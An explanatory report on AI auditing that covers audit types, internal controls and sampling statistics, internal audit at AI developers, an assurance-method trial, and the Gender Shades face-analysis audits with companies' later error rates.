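# AI auditing as a safeguard: whether audits reduce risk, strengthen internal controls and earn trust

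## What an AI audit is, and the three benefits claimed for it

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system, or of the organisation that runs it, against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. The criteria may come from a law, an industry standard or a company's claims about its own product. An auditor might compare how often a hiring program recommends men and women, or go through a developer's records to see whether staff followed the company's release rules. Audits have long been routine in finance and food safety. The practice is newer in AI, and Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) call its current state "muddled and imprecise" in *AI auditing*.

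Accountants, internal auditors, policy researchers and AI companies recommend audits, arguing that they reduce the harm AI systems do, strengthen controls inside the companies that build or use those systems, and give consumers a reason to trust the products. Whether audits have these three effects depends on the kind of audit.

### Audits, evaluations, red teams and inspections

People in the field often use these words interchangeably. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the US digital-rights organisation the Center for Democracy & Technology, warns that this leaves the parties to an audit expecting different things from it.

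An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, a tester might send a chatbot a thousand requests for help with fraud and count the refusals. The count becomes evidence for an audit once someone has set an acceptable refusal rate (beforehand, as Bogen recommends) and an auditor reports whether the system reached it. Some audits need no model test because they examine how the company makes its decisions.

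In a red-team exercise, people act as attackers and try to make the system misbehave. Bogen points out that organisers use the method for two different purposes. They need a broad mix of testers who can choose their own approach to discover harms that nobody foresaw, but specialists and a fixed protocol to test whether a particular safeguard works. In either case, if a red team finds no problems, this shows only that those testers failed in the time they had, not that the system meets a standard.

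A regulator's inspection may look just like an audit to those involved, and Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, count regulators among the auditors. But regulators have legal powers that audit firms, which only report their findings, do not. European data protection authorities, for example, have broad authority to run compliance tests, and companies that break the rules face fines.

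### Who does the auditing

A company can audit its own AI system if the people who check it are separate from the people who built it. Birhane and colleagues make that separation part of their definition of an audit. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) similarly describes a product team's examination of its own product as "evaluation" or "assurance", and says the value of any in-house audit depends on the power and independence of the unit that does it.

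A company can also hire an outside firm. The company under audit (the auditee) usually picks and pays the firm, and the contract sets what the firm will examine and how closely. Finally, journalists, academics and campaign groups choose their own targets and audit them without asking permission. They struggle to get information, and Birhane and colleagues note that they risk retaliation from the company and attacks on their methods once they publish. Still, *Outsider Oversight* (2022) credits such audits with prompting congressional hearings and the recall or radical redesign of deployed algorithms. It also notes that legislative proposals have mostly favoured audits that companies commission, pay for and control.

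Researchers label these arrangements inconsistently. Cen and Alur call a hired firm an "external" auditor and use "third-party" only for people the company did not hire. Birhane and colleagues call the same hired firm "internal" because it has a contract with the company it audits. A reader who sees the phrase "external audit" therefore has to check whether the auditor had such a contract.

### Internal control, with one example

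An internal control is a rule, check or technical barrier that an organisation uses to prevent, detect or correct errors and harm. For example, a bank that runs a customer chatbot might require a manager outside the development team to read the safety test results and sign off each new version of the model before it goes live. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), guidance from COSO, a US body sponsored by five accounting and auditing associations, recommends similar controls, such as separating the people who configure an AI system from those who approve it, and documenting approvals for changes to prompts and thresholds. In COSO's example, an AI agent matches accounting records and posts the entries itself when its confidence is high enough. Changing the confidence threshold requires approval from several people, a logged record and a sample check of the results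 afterwards.

A sign-off can fail in its design or in its operation, and auditors test for both under PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for examining financial controls at companies listed in the United States. Design effectiveness concerns whether the control would work if competent people with the right authority followed it. The bank's rule has a design flaw if the manager sees only a summary written by the developers, or if it covers new models but not changes to the chatbot's standing instructions, which can alter its behaviour just as much. Operating effectiveness concerns whether people did follow the control and had the competence and authority to do so. Suppose the bank released forty updates last year, and the auditor compares the approval and release times and finds that the manager signed six of them the morning after release. The control then failed in operation, even though its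 design was sound.

The PCAOB standard also ranks the ways of gathering evidence, from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, reading the documents, and performing the control again. Asking staff is never enough by itself to support a conclusion that a control works. For the chatbot, performing the control again means that the auditor takes the test results the manager saw and decides independently whether they justified a release. Tests that cover a longer period provide stronger evidence. Concluding that a control works takes more evidence than concluding that it has failed, so a favorable result from a short audit deserves caution.

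Some of these habits work less well for AI. The PCAOB standard generally treats an automated control as less risky than a human one, as long as the surrounding IT controls are effective. That is reasonable for software that gives the same answer every time, but generative AI does not, and COSO advises treating its outputs as claims that need validation. COSO also warns that models and their settings can change quickly, sometimes without notice, so a control that an auditor tested in March may rely on a different system by June.

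### Three lines, and two strengths of assurance

Large organisations commonly divide the work of control according to the three lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). The first line is the operating staff, who own the risk. At the bank, this is the team that builds and runs the chatbot. The second line is the risk, compliance and security specialists, who advise, monitor and challenge that team. The third line, internal audit, checks the work of the other two and answers to the board, which hires and fires the head of audit.

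The most important boundary is between the risk specialists and internal audit. Under the IIA's model, the specialists are never fully independent of management, whatever their reporting lines, because their advice feeds into management's decisions. Internal auditors stay independent by keeping out of those decisions and by declining to give assurance on work they were recently responsible for. If the head of internal audit designed the bank's sign-off rule, somebody else has to audit it. A new version of the model appeared on 8 July 2026, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position*. Mims (2026) explains in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, a summary for an accounting firm, that the new version keeps this structure.

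The company employs all three lines, though, and internal audit reports to the board and management, so customers and the public need assurance from outside the company. Assurance here means the justified confidence that an audit gives to people who cannot check for themselves (a stricter sense than Diakopoulos gives the word), and it has two levels. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard for assurance on matters other than historical financial information, defines them by the risk that the auditor's conclusion is wrong.

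For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce that risk to an acceptably low level and then states an opinion, for example, that the sign-off control operated effectively during the year. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk of error, and states only whether anything came to light that suggests a material misstatement. "We found no problem" after a few interviews and a handful of documents is a limited-assurance conclusion. It can be honest and useful, but a customer who skims the report may well mistake it for reasonable assurance, and neither is a guarantee.

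### The three claims, step by step

Audits are claimed to reduce harm, meaning that people suffer less injury, loss or unfair treatment from an AI system than they would have without the audit. The simplest way this can happen is that the auditor finds a fault the company had missed or ignored, and someone with authority then fixes it and checks that the fix works, which auditors call remediation. Audits can also work by deterrence, because staff who expect a check take more care beforehand, particularly if they cannot predict what the auditor will look at. The PCAOB standard tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year to keep them unpredictable. Buyers can add pressure by avoiding systems that fail an audit or never had one.

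The claim about internal controls is narrower. It is that after an audit, a company's rules and checks are better designed or staff follow them more reliably. At the bank, the auditor finds the six late signatures, the bank makes release technically impossible without a signature, and managers take the form seriously because they know someone will compare the timestamps. Corporate customers who demand an audit report before they buy give the bank another reason to improve its controls. This claim can be true even if the claim about harm is false, because a company can keep perfect approval records for a product that hurts people.

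Audits could earn consumers' trust by reporting on AI models that consumers cannot inspect themselves. Cen and Alur compare this to the US car industry, where manufacturers must check and disclose their cars' fuel economy and face audits by the Environmental Protection Agency. Other auditors confirm the claims that carmakers use to stand out from rivals. For AI, an auditor would identify which systems fall short, and buyers who saw and understood the results would switch to better ones. The prospect of lost sales would then deter developers from carelessness and give them a financial reason to fix faults. More trust is not a benefit in itself, because trust should rise for systems that deserve it and fall for the others.

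### Where the chains break

The auditor may use the wrong criteria. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, recall an algorithm that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care by predicting their future health costs. Less money had historically gone to Black patients than to white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Researchers calculated in 2019 that predicting something closer to medical need would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. An auditor who tested only how well the system predicted costs could have passed it.

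Auditors cannot detect problems if they have too little access. Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, which means sending the system inputs of the auditor's choice and recording the outputs. They note that this evidence comes from the system itself and that the method still works when the developer changes the underlying technology, but that it cannot show what the developers intended or whether they follow good practice. Questioning the bank's chatbot, for example, would not uncover the late signatures. Other audits need deeper access to the model. Diakopoulos gives the example of an auditor who wants to know whether further training would remove a model's guardrails, for which access to the model's internal parameters helps. Time also matters, because the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko (2026) reports in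 *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

An auditor that isn't independent may find a fault and understate it, or agree in advance not to look for it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a firm that accepts a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favourable report on controls it may have helped to design, and customers then mistake the limited finding for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would presumably gain from the stricter qualifications the article proposes, but the conflict of interest it describes is real. A bad audit can also be worse than none. *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, from the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, warns that inadequate audits can hide problems and give poorly designed AI a kind of approval.

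Finally, an audit can fail to reduce risk even when the auditor has done everything right. Bogen found that nearly all the goals people set for AI assessment rest on the assumption that findings will somehow move institutions to reduce the risk, but ideas about what would move them differ widely. Bogen was blunter in September 2026, saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

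Diakopoulos builds a general account on this point. Audits produce information, which regulators, citizen groups and others who hold companies accountable must then understand and use. It can help a company improve a product, let people contest a decision, show whether a firm complied with a rule, or clarify who was responsible for a failure. A better method leaves the company less room to dispute what the findings mean. But an audit cannot guarantee that anyone acts on them, and some effects of AI on society, such as those that emerge only over many years, are hard to audit at all. Deterrence also depends on the prospect of action, because a team that tidies its approvals before the auditor arrives does so expecting a bad report to have consequences.

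The record so far gives this view some support. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic papers on AI auditing from 2018 to 2022, along with examples from journalism, law firms, regulators, consultancies and civil society, and found that only some of the audits led to results such as a recall, a redesign or a ban. This is limited evidence against mandatory audits by hired firms, because many of the academic authors had only the access the public has and nobody was obliged to answer them.

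### Questions for each case

Whether an audit worked as a safeguard therefore depends on facts about the particular arrangement, and six questions bring most of them out.

1. Against what criteria did the auditor judge, and who chose them?
2. What could the auditor see: outputs only, the model itself, internal records, staff?
3. Who chose the auditor, and who paid?
4. What did the auditor publish, and could the company hold anything back?
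5. Who had a duty to act on the findings, and what happened if they did not?
6. What changed afterwards, and how much of the change did the audit cause?

The hardest question to answer is what effect audits have. Companies that volunteer for an audit may already be the careful ones, and a company that fixes a fault after an audit might have fixed it anyway. Showing that the audit made a difference requires a comparison with similar companies that had no audit or a different kind.

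## Internal audit of a company's own AI

Internal auditors can examine an AI system before it reaches customers, when outsiders usually cannot see it. Their profession argues that this strengthens a company's controls. The argument is plausible, and practitioners have developed it in some detail, but the evidence so far consists mostly of methods, small trials and surveys of auditors.

### The practitioners' case

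*AI auditing strengthens internal controls, compliance, and trust* (Brown, 2026), written for the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), reports on a talk that Kavin Anburaj, an internal audit director at Meta, gave to an AICPA committee in autumn 2025. Anburaj gave three reasons to audit AI. Managers increasingly base decisions on AI output. Governments are writing rules that somebody has to turn into points an auditor can check. And a single biased model can make headlines and lose a company its users' trust. The last reason is about protecting the company, which also protects users as long as the fault would become public.

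Anburaj divides the work into three kinds of audit. In a governance audit, the auditor checks whether the company has the right policies, roles, approvals and monitoring for its AI, and whether staff have put them into practice. At a bank with a customer chatbot, for example, this audit would find late sign-offs. In a model audit, which Anburaj calls the "crux", the auditor looks for wrong or corrupted data and checks whether the developers built the model correctly. In a functionality audit, the auditor checks whether the outputs match the model's purpose, whether any are unexpected, and whether the company should limit what the model may do. The last two are not clearly separated, since Brown describes stress testing under functionality audits but assigns it to model audits.

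No single audit covers every risk, as Anburaj says, so the auditor has to choose what to audit. A company that has passed only a governance audit can truthfully say that its AI has been audited, even if nobody has checked any of the AI's outputs.

Anburaj also named four constraints. There is no standard framework, so each organisation makes up its own. The technology changes so fast that auditors have to keep learning. Many companies buy their models from suppliers and can audit them only if the contract gives them that right. Finally, engineering teams may resist, and auditors need to win their trust. Brown concludes that well-run audits strengthen controls and compliance, but gives no example of a control that changed.

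The large accounting firms give similar advice at greater length. PwC's *Responsible AI and internal audit* (2025) recommends first listing every AI system in the company, including tools that came inside purchased software, because auditors cannot plan to check a system that nobody has listed. It then recommends testing both the design and the operation of controls on high-impact models, and reviewing high-risk models before launch. KPMG's *Auditing artificial intelligence* (2025) has a longer list of audits and reviews, including one of how the company chooses and manages its AI vendors, which is directly relevant to Anburaj's third constraint. The list also includes useful work that is not auditing, such as workshops to educate staff about governance.

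Both firms want internal auditors involved early. KPMG suggests that they advise a company while it sets up its AI programme, then audit the controls once they are running. Faults are cheaper to fix at the design stage, but auditors who helped shape a control must leave its audit to someone else. A large department can assign different people, but a department of three may have to hire an outsider.

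KPMG and PwC both sell this work and offer it at the end of their documents. Their advice may still be right, and much of it is ordinary good practice. The two firms and the AICPA agree on how to audit AI, which shows that people in the trade share a view but isn't evidence that the audits work.

### The 2020 framework

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea of a step-by-step internal audit of AI. Eight of its nine authors worked at Google. The proposal was a response to the weakness of outside audits, which mostly took place after a system had affected people and relied on its outputs alone. In the proposed scheme, a dedicated team of employees audits a product during development and can recommend that the company abandon it. Without agreed standards, the auditors use the company's own published AI principles as their criteria.

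The framework has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection (SMACTR). Raji and colleagues illustrate it with two invented products, a tool that screens reports of child abuse and a photo booth that takes the picture when it detects a smile.

1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the product is for and whom it could affect. They write an ethical review and an assessment of its social impact before they do much with the system itself.
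2. **Mapping.** They record who built which part, interview the engineers and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering in which a team lists the ways a product could fail and what would follow. With the screening tool, a false alarm could break up a family and a missed case could cost a child's life.
3. **Artifact collection.** The auditors gather the project's documents and note which are missing. Two matter most: a datasheet describing the training data, and a model card describing the model's intended uses and its performance for different groups. The photo booth's datasheet shows that about 78 percent of the people in the training pictures were 45 or younger.
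4. **Testing.** They try to make the system fail, starting with the risks they ranked highest, and then rate each risk by likelihood and severity. The smile detector turns out to work less well for some under-represented groups.
5. **Reflection.** The auditors compare the results with the company's principles, agree a plan of repairs with the engineers and write a report. They also keep a design history file, as makers of medical devices must, so that someone can later reconstruct the main decisions.

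The photo booth goes ahead once the developers have retrained the model on more varied pictures and switched the smile trigger off by default. The company may stall or cancel the screening tool.

The framework's main strength is that it ties each conclusion to a document that another person can check. Raji and colleagues ask how close to equal the error rates for different groups must be, but do not settle on a figure. They also leave aside how a company should decide which systems to audit. Because both products are fictional, the paper can show how an audit could run but not how real managers respond when auditors tell them to cancel a product.

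### What has followed

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, distinguishes two meanings of "internal audit". The term can refer to any audit by a company's own staff, which is how Raji and colleagues use it, or to the permanent unit that forms the third line in the IIA's model. If managers ignore a finding, only auditors in such a unit have a regular way to report it to the board.

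Schuett argues that developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, need an internal audit unit. Researchers who want to release a model often test it themselves and may play down a worrying result, so someone with no stake in the release should challenge their interpretation. Part-time board members depend on executives for information, and internal auditors can tell them how far to trust it. The unit could also take reports from employees who fear retaliation. Judging from public information, Schuett found no such unit at any of the leading developers. Anburaj's post shows that at least Meta has one, although she now works mainly on privacy and the safety of young users.

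Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, discuss the practical choices. Like Anburaj, they distinguish governance audits from model audits, but their third kind covers the systems around a model, such as access controls, logging and incident response. They point out that findings about a model go out of date fastest, because people keep discovering new ways around its safeguards. A governance audit is cheaper and stays valid longer, but it can fail to reflect what engineers actually do. In 2017, for example, the credit agency Equifax had documented risk registers and incident procedures but still left known vulnerabilities unpatched until attackers used them.

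Companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear about every 110 days, so three could appear between audits. They suggest keeping the yearly cycle for governance and stable systems, auditing the riskiest areas more often after an incident or a jump in capability, and adding quick reviews of six to eight weeks, which give only limited assurance.

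Standards have begun to fill the gap that Anburaj described. In February 2026 COSO adapted the 17 principles of its general internal control framework to eight types of generative AI use, with minimum controls for each. An auditor at a company without its own rules can at least start from those. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must make someone responsible for giving the board assurance about how they handle systemic risk, but can choose who does the work. The White House accord of September 2026 also requires an internal team.

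AI companies have adopted internal audit unevenly. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a comparison of companies' safety frameworks by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists some frameworks that mention neither internal nor external audit, and some companies that have published no framework. By July 2026 the leading developers had published fuller frameworks, but the institute still found in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that these sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits and clear authority to make decisions.

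### One control test, with numbers

In a governance audit, auditors often test whether staff followed an approval rule. Suppose a company made 2,000 changes to its AI models last year and a manager had to approve each one. The auditor picks 59 of the changes at random and finds an approval for every one.

If 5 percent of the changes lacked approval, the chance of picking 59 approved changes in a row would be 0.95 to the power of 59, or about 4.8 percent. Because that is unlikely, an auditor who finds that all 59 were approved can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 5 percent of changes lack approval. A sample of 58 would fall just short, because the chance would be 5.1 percent.

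An auditor who wants to allow for one missing approval needs to sample 93 changes. If 5 percent of changes lacked approval, a sample of that size would contain no exceptions about 0.85 percent of the time and exactly one about 4.15 percent of the time, a total of just under 5 percent. The larger sample also makes a good control less likely to fail. If only 1 percent of changes lacked approval, the company would fail the 59-change test about 45 percent of the time and the 93-change test about 24 percent of the time.

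The auditor has to choose one of these plans in advance. An auditor who samples 59 items, finds an exception and only then adds 34 more gives a bad control a second chance to pass, which raises the risk of wrongly passing it from 5 percent to about 7.5 percent.

The calculation also assumes that the list of changes is complete. An engineer who skips the approval may skip the log too, and no sample can include a change that nobody recorded. PwC's advice to check the inventory first therefore matters more than the exact sample size. Sampling makes little sense when there are few changes. A random sample of ten of the bank's forty chatbot updates would miss all six late signatures about 15 percent of the time, and checking all forty would not take long.

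Sampling becomes much harder as failures become rarer. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below a given limit, an auditor needs roughly three divided by that limit in trials, with no failures observed.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 5 in 100 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |

Even the last row may not be strict enough. A chatbot that fails dangerously in 1 of every 100,000 conversations would still do so ten times a day if it held a million conversations daily. A computer can run 300,000 test conversations, but a person who spent a minute judging each would need 5,000 hours. If another program does the judging, its mistakes limit what the test can show. Random test questions are also a poor guide to attacks, because attackers look specifically for the inputs that fail.

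Other industries faced this problem long ago. Raji and colleagues mention that the standard for critical aircraft systems is at most one failure in a billion hours of use. A single aircraft would need about 340,000 years to complete three billion hours of testing without a failure. Engineers in that field also study how designs could fail and trace each part of a system back to a safety requirement.

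AI auditors can similarly sample the routine barriers against a disaster, even if the disaster has never happened and so can't be sampled itself. For example, they can check whether staff reviewed safety alerts on time or whether former employees lost their access to the model. A good result shows that each barrier usually works, but the barriers could still all fail together in an emergency.

### A trial on two real systems

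Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, tried a new audit method on real products. They designed it for outside assessors but say a company's own qualified staff could use it too. They prefer "assurance" to "audit" because they want the process to be constructive and to run throughout development. The method still checks products against stated criteria and ends in a graded report.

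The method has four instruments. The first is a table of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, from the decision to use AI to monitoring after release. It covers leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and the people the system affects. The second is a set of interview questions for each of these groups. The third is a maturity matrix, which describes four levels of practice for each topic, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and scores the team's process separately from its results. The fourth is a report template with four possible overall grades. The lowest means the assessors did not get enough access to judge, so a company cannot get a clean result by refusing to share information.

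The first product was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm. The researchers interviewed four employees and learned that leaders had pushed the project through to show activity in AI, with little evidence that it was technically feasible. The team had not properly consulted the intended users. One designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". Users responded badly to the tool in testing, and the firm abandoned it before the researchers arrived.

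The second product, at a public agency, was meant to help allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. Three successive teams had worked on it, and some knowledge of the early decisions was lost when the people who made them left. The researchers interviewed seven people, including three users. One user wanted to know how the model would affect people in need of housing but had no way to find out. The same user found parts of the interview hard to follow and doubted that people seeking housing would understand the questions at all.

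An auditor who tested only the model's accuracy would have missed most of these useful findings. An early check on the tagging tool might have saved the firm the cost of building it. But the researchers already knew that this project had failed, and hindsight makes the causes of a failure easier to see. They had also used their interviews about the tagging tool to write the maturity matrix, so only the housing tool came close to being a fresh test of the finished method.

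The six experts, who worked in finance, the car industry and a non-profit, gave their opinions after a ten-minute presentation. Most found the method sound and thought professionals could learn it easily. One called it too general, and another thought it suited general-purpose AI less well. They disagreed about how often assessors would make mistakes, and one warned that mistakes could be severe if the system was risky. The researchers found the experts through their own contacts, and none of the experts had used the method.

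Kim and colleagues, whose work was partly funded by PwC and a US government standards agency, describe their evidence as exploratory. They did not collect data, performance records or project documents from either organisation, so the half of the method that judges outcomes remains largely untested. They also did not interview anyone affected by the systems or check whether either organisation later acted on a recommendation. The trial supports the claim that structured interviews can reveal problems, but Kim and colleagues say that showing the method reduces harm would require a randomised study over several years, in which some organisations use it and others carry on as before.

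### Auditors who depend on their employer

One objection to internal audit is that the company can put pressure on the auditors, because it pays them and controls their careers. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit, and warn that an audit can turn into reputation management. Schuett adds that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent.

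The Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit*, which surveyed 373 heads of internal audit in late 2025, gives some idea of the pressure on them. Most had formal independence, with 85 percent answering to a board or audit committee for their plans, evaluation and pay. But at listed companies outside the financial sector, day-to-day matters such as expenses and staffing mostly went through the chief financial officer.

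In the same survey, 34 percent of heads of audit were also responsible for their organisation's risk management programme, which internal auditors are supposed to check. The share who called their funding insufficient rose from 22 to 30 percent in a year, and the share reporting budget cuts rose from 11 to 19 percent. When budgets shrink, even an honest auditor may leave the most difficult AI project out of the audit plan.

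The best argument for internal audit is that insiders can see more and stay longer. Before a model reaches the public, an internal auditor may be able to read its training data, earlier versions of it and the messages in which a team argued about its release. Gomez and colleagues add that insiders can work within the company's own security, so secrets such as the model's parameters do not have to leave the company. Insiders are also still there six months later to check whether the engineers made the promised repair. An outside team that visits for three weeks will find that difficult, and may be unable to tell which written rules people actually follow.

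Where no law requires an outside audit, the practical alternative to an internal auditor who depends on the company may be no auditor at all. One expert interviewed by Kim and colleagues, a lawyer at a car company, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to a third-party assessment.

There is a strong case that internal audits can improve controls even though the auditors work for the company. An employee can find a late signature in the records as well as an outsider can. Independence matters more when a finding depends on judgement and would be expensive to act on, such as a conclusion that the company should delay its main product. It matters most for persuading the public, who cannot see whether the auditor was under pressure and rarely get to read the report.

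Companies can combine in-house and outsourced auditing. Gomez and colleagues call this co-sourcing: a head of audit inside the company plans the work, tracks fixes and brings in outside specialists for technical or contentious parts. They consider this the best balance, though it takes more coordination and can leave it unclear who is responsible for a finding. The mix can also change over time, as it did at the British bank Monzo, which went from a fully outsourced audit function in 2018 to a largely in-house one by 2024. Using outside specialists is not enough by itself, because managers can still bury a report that only they and the board receive.

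### What the surveys can and cannot tell

Recent surveys suggest that many audit departments are not ready to audit AI. In a January 2025 KPMG poll of 1,500 people in audit and risk jobs, 56 percent said their teams did not feel prepared to do so. *Focus on the Future 2026*, a survey report by the audit software vendor AuditBoard, also concludes that readiness lags far behind expectations. The survey covered 213 internal audit leaders worldwide, according to the trade publication Auto Remarketing. Most felt confined to a compliance role, and *Internal Audit in Tumultuous Times*, a commentary on the results by Radical Compliance, takes this to mean that routine audits of financial reporting leave them no time for more ambitious work.

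Most respondents to KPMG's *2026 Nordic Internal Audit Survey* expected internal audit to play an important or crucial part in assurance over AI within three years, although many departments were not yet able to do so. Auditors have been quicker to use AI than to audit it. Gartner (2026) polled 161 heads of audit in May and found that 93 percent of their departments used AI in some way.

These figures measure how auditors see their own skills and prospects, not whether controls worked better after an audit. Several come from vendors and consultancies that gain from reports of a skills gap. Evidence from outside AI is more encouraging. Schuett cites studies that link internal audit with stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention, and one that found internal audits of IT could improve information security. Most of these findings are associations, though, and good management may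 explain both the audit department and the controls. Researchers have studied legally required audits of financial controls more thoroughly.

A company could test at modest cost whether internal audits improve its controls. It could choose at random which of its AI teams to audit this year and which to leave until next year, and measure the share of changes made without proper approval in both groups before and after this year's audits. If that share fell further among the audited teams, the audits would have improved the approval control. To learn whether users were safer, the company would also have to count the harmful failures that reached them.

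## A public audit of face analysis systems and what the companies changed

In the spring of 2017, two researchers tested face analysis products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company that sells Face++. None of the companies had hired them or agreed to the test. Fifteen months later, one of the researchers helped repeat the test and added two more companies. The two rounds allow a rough comparison of the first three companies before and after public criticism, and of those three with the two that had not been criticized.

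### The first audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested a single function of face analysis software, which was labeling a photographed face as male or female. Developers who bought the service sent in pictures over the internet and received labels back, so the researchers could test the models directly with no more access than any customer had.

In two existing sets of test pictures, about 80 and 86 percent of the people had lighter skin. Women with darker skin made up only 4.4 percent of one set, so a product could fail on most of them and still score well overall. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own test set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They picked countries with many women in parliament and with populations near opposite ends of the range of skin colour. The portraits were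 easy for the software to analyse because most subjects faced the camera in even light.

A dermatologist rated each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the three darkest as "darker". They recorded sex from names, titles and appearance, using the same two labels as the products. The four resulting groups were darker-skinned women (about 270 people), darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

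All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. Microsoft mislabelled 20.8 percent of them, Face++ 34.5 percent and IBM 34.7 percent, while no product mislabelled more than 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. Guessing would mislabel 50 percent. The problem was not visible in the products' overall accuracy, which ranged from 87.9 to 93.7 percent.

Poorer photographs from some African parliaments could have produced the same pattern, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, where the portraits were good and included many people with lighter skin. Microsoft's product mislabelled 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. The cause of these errors is less certain. Buolamwini and Gebru thought that darker skin might go together with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender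 Classification Error?* (2021) cites a later study in which skin type alone made very little difference.

Gebru worked at the time for Microsoft Research, part of one of the audited companies. But outsiders could check the method. The experiments in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) used a close copy of the portrait set, built from its published description.

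### What the companies did

The three companies received the paper on 19 December 2017, with their names removed, so that they could respond before publication. On 9 February 2018, The New York Times reported the results and the paper was published, naming the companies. Security researchers handle software flaws in much the same way, warning the company privately and then publishing whether or not it has acted. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the paper, while Microsoft and Megvii took about six months.

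*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested the new versions on the same portraits in August 2018. It also tested systems from Amazon, whose face recognition product police were using, and Kairos, a small company that had commented publicly on the first audit. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, August 2018 | All faces, August 2018 |
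|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7 | 17.0 | 0.3 | 4.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 | 0.0 | 6.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 | 0.0 | 8.7 |

Microsoft cut the number of darker-skinned women it mislabelled from about 56 of 270 to about four. IBM halved its error rate but still mislabelled one in six. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.46 percent for this group on its own copy of the test, but it counted only answers given with more than 99 percent confidence. Raji and Buolamwini counted the software's top label regardless of confidence. A developer who used every answer would have seen an error rate closer to 17 percent.

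### How much of this the audit caused

IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, and Microsoft described changes to its training data and testing. The audit very likely influenced both companies. Megvii said the least of the three, so the only evidence that the audit influenced it is the timing of its changes. But Raji and Buolamwini read only English-language statements and American media, so they could have missed a response in Chinese.

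The two unnamed companies are of limited use for comparison because nobody had tested them in 2017. They might have been improving just as fast from a worse start, and Raji and Buolamwini accept that they cannot tell. Five companies is also a very small sample. If the audit had no effect and the three named companies had been picked at random, they would still have had the three lowest error rates for darker-skinned women one time in ten. The researchers actually chose them partly for their market position and public demonstrations, and such companies may respond faster to any problem.

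Face analysis might have been getting better everywhere. This is less likely to be the full explanation, because Amazon and Kairos performed about as well in August 2018 as the named companies had in May 2017. The gains went mostly to darker-skinned women, which fits both a response to the audit and ordinary progress. The products already labelled almost every lighter-skinned man correctly, so any improvement would have shown up mainly in the groups with high error rates.

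The companies could also have tuned their products to the test. Nobody had given them the portraits by August 2018, but they could have rebuilt the set from the paper, as IBM did. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) provides a useful check because it used new photographs, of 80 celebrities. In October 2019 it tested Microsoft, Amazon and a company that no earlier study had audited, Clarifai. For gender, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups was 0.25 percentage points at Microsoft, 0.5 at Amazon and 19.1 at Clarifai. Microsoft's improvement had carried over to faces outside the original set. Amazon, which *Actionable Auditing* had named in the meantime, now did almost equally well on all four groups. The results cannot be compared exactly with those from 2018 because the photographs differ, and the companies may have trained on pictures of the same celebrities.

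When the researchers asked the same products to estimate age, which earlier audits had not tested, the gaps were 29.5 points at Microsoft and 29.1 at Amazon. If the companies had made general improvements for darker-skinned women, one would expect some benefit in age estimates too. Part of the gap may exist because age is harder to estimate, but the contrast suggests that the companies fixed what outsiders had measured and published. This is good evidence that public exposure worked, but there is equally good reason to doubt that it led to much improvement beyond the published test.

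Buolamwini co-wrote both the original audit and the study that judged its success. This overlap is less of a concern for the error rates, which other people could measure again, than for the explanation of why they fell. The audit very probably led Microsoft and IBM to fix the problem sooner than they would have otherwise, but how much sooner is unknown.

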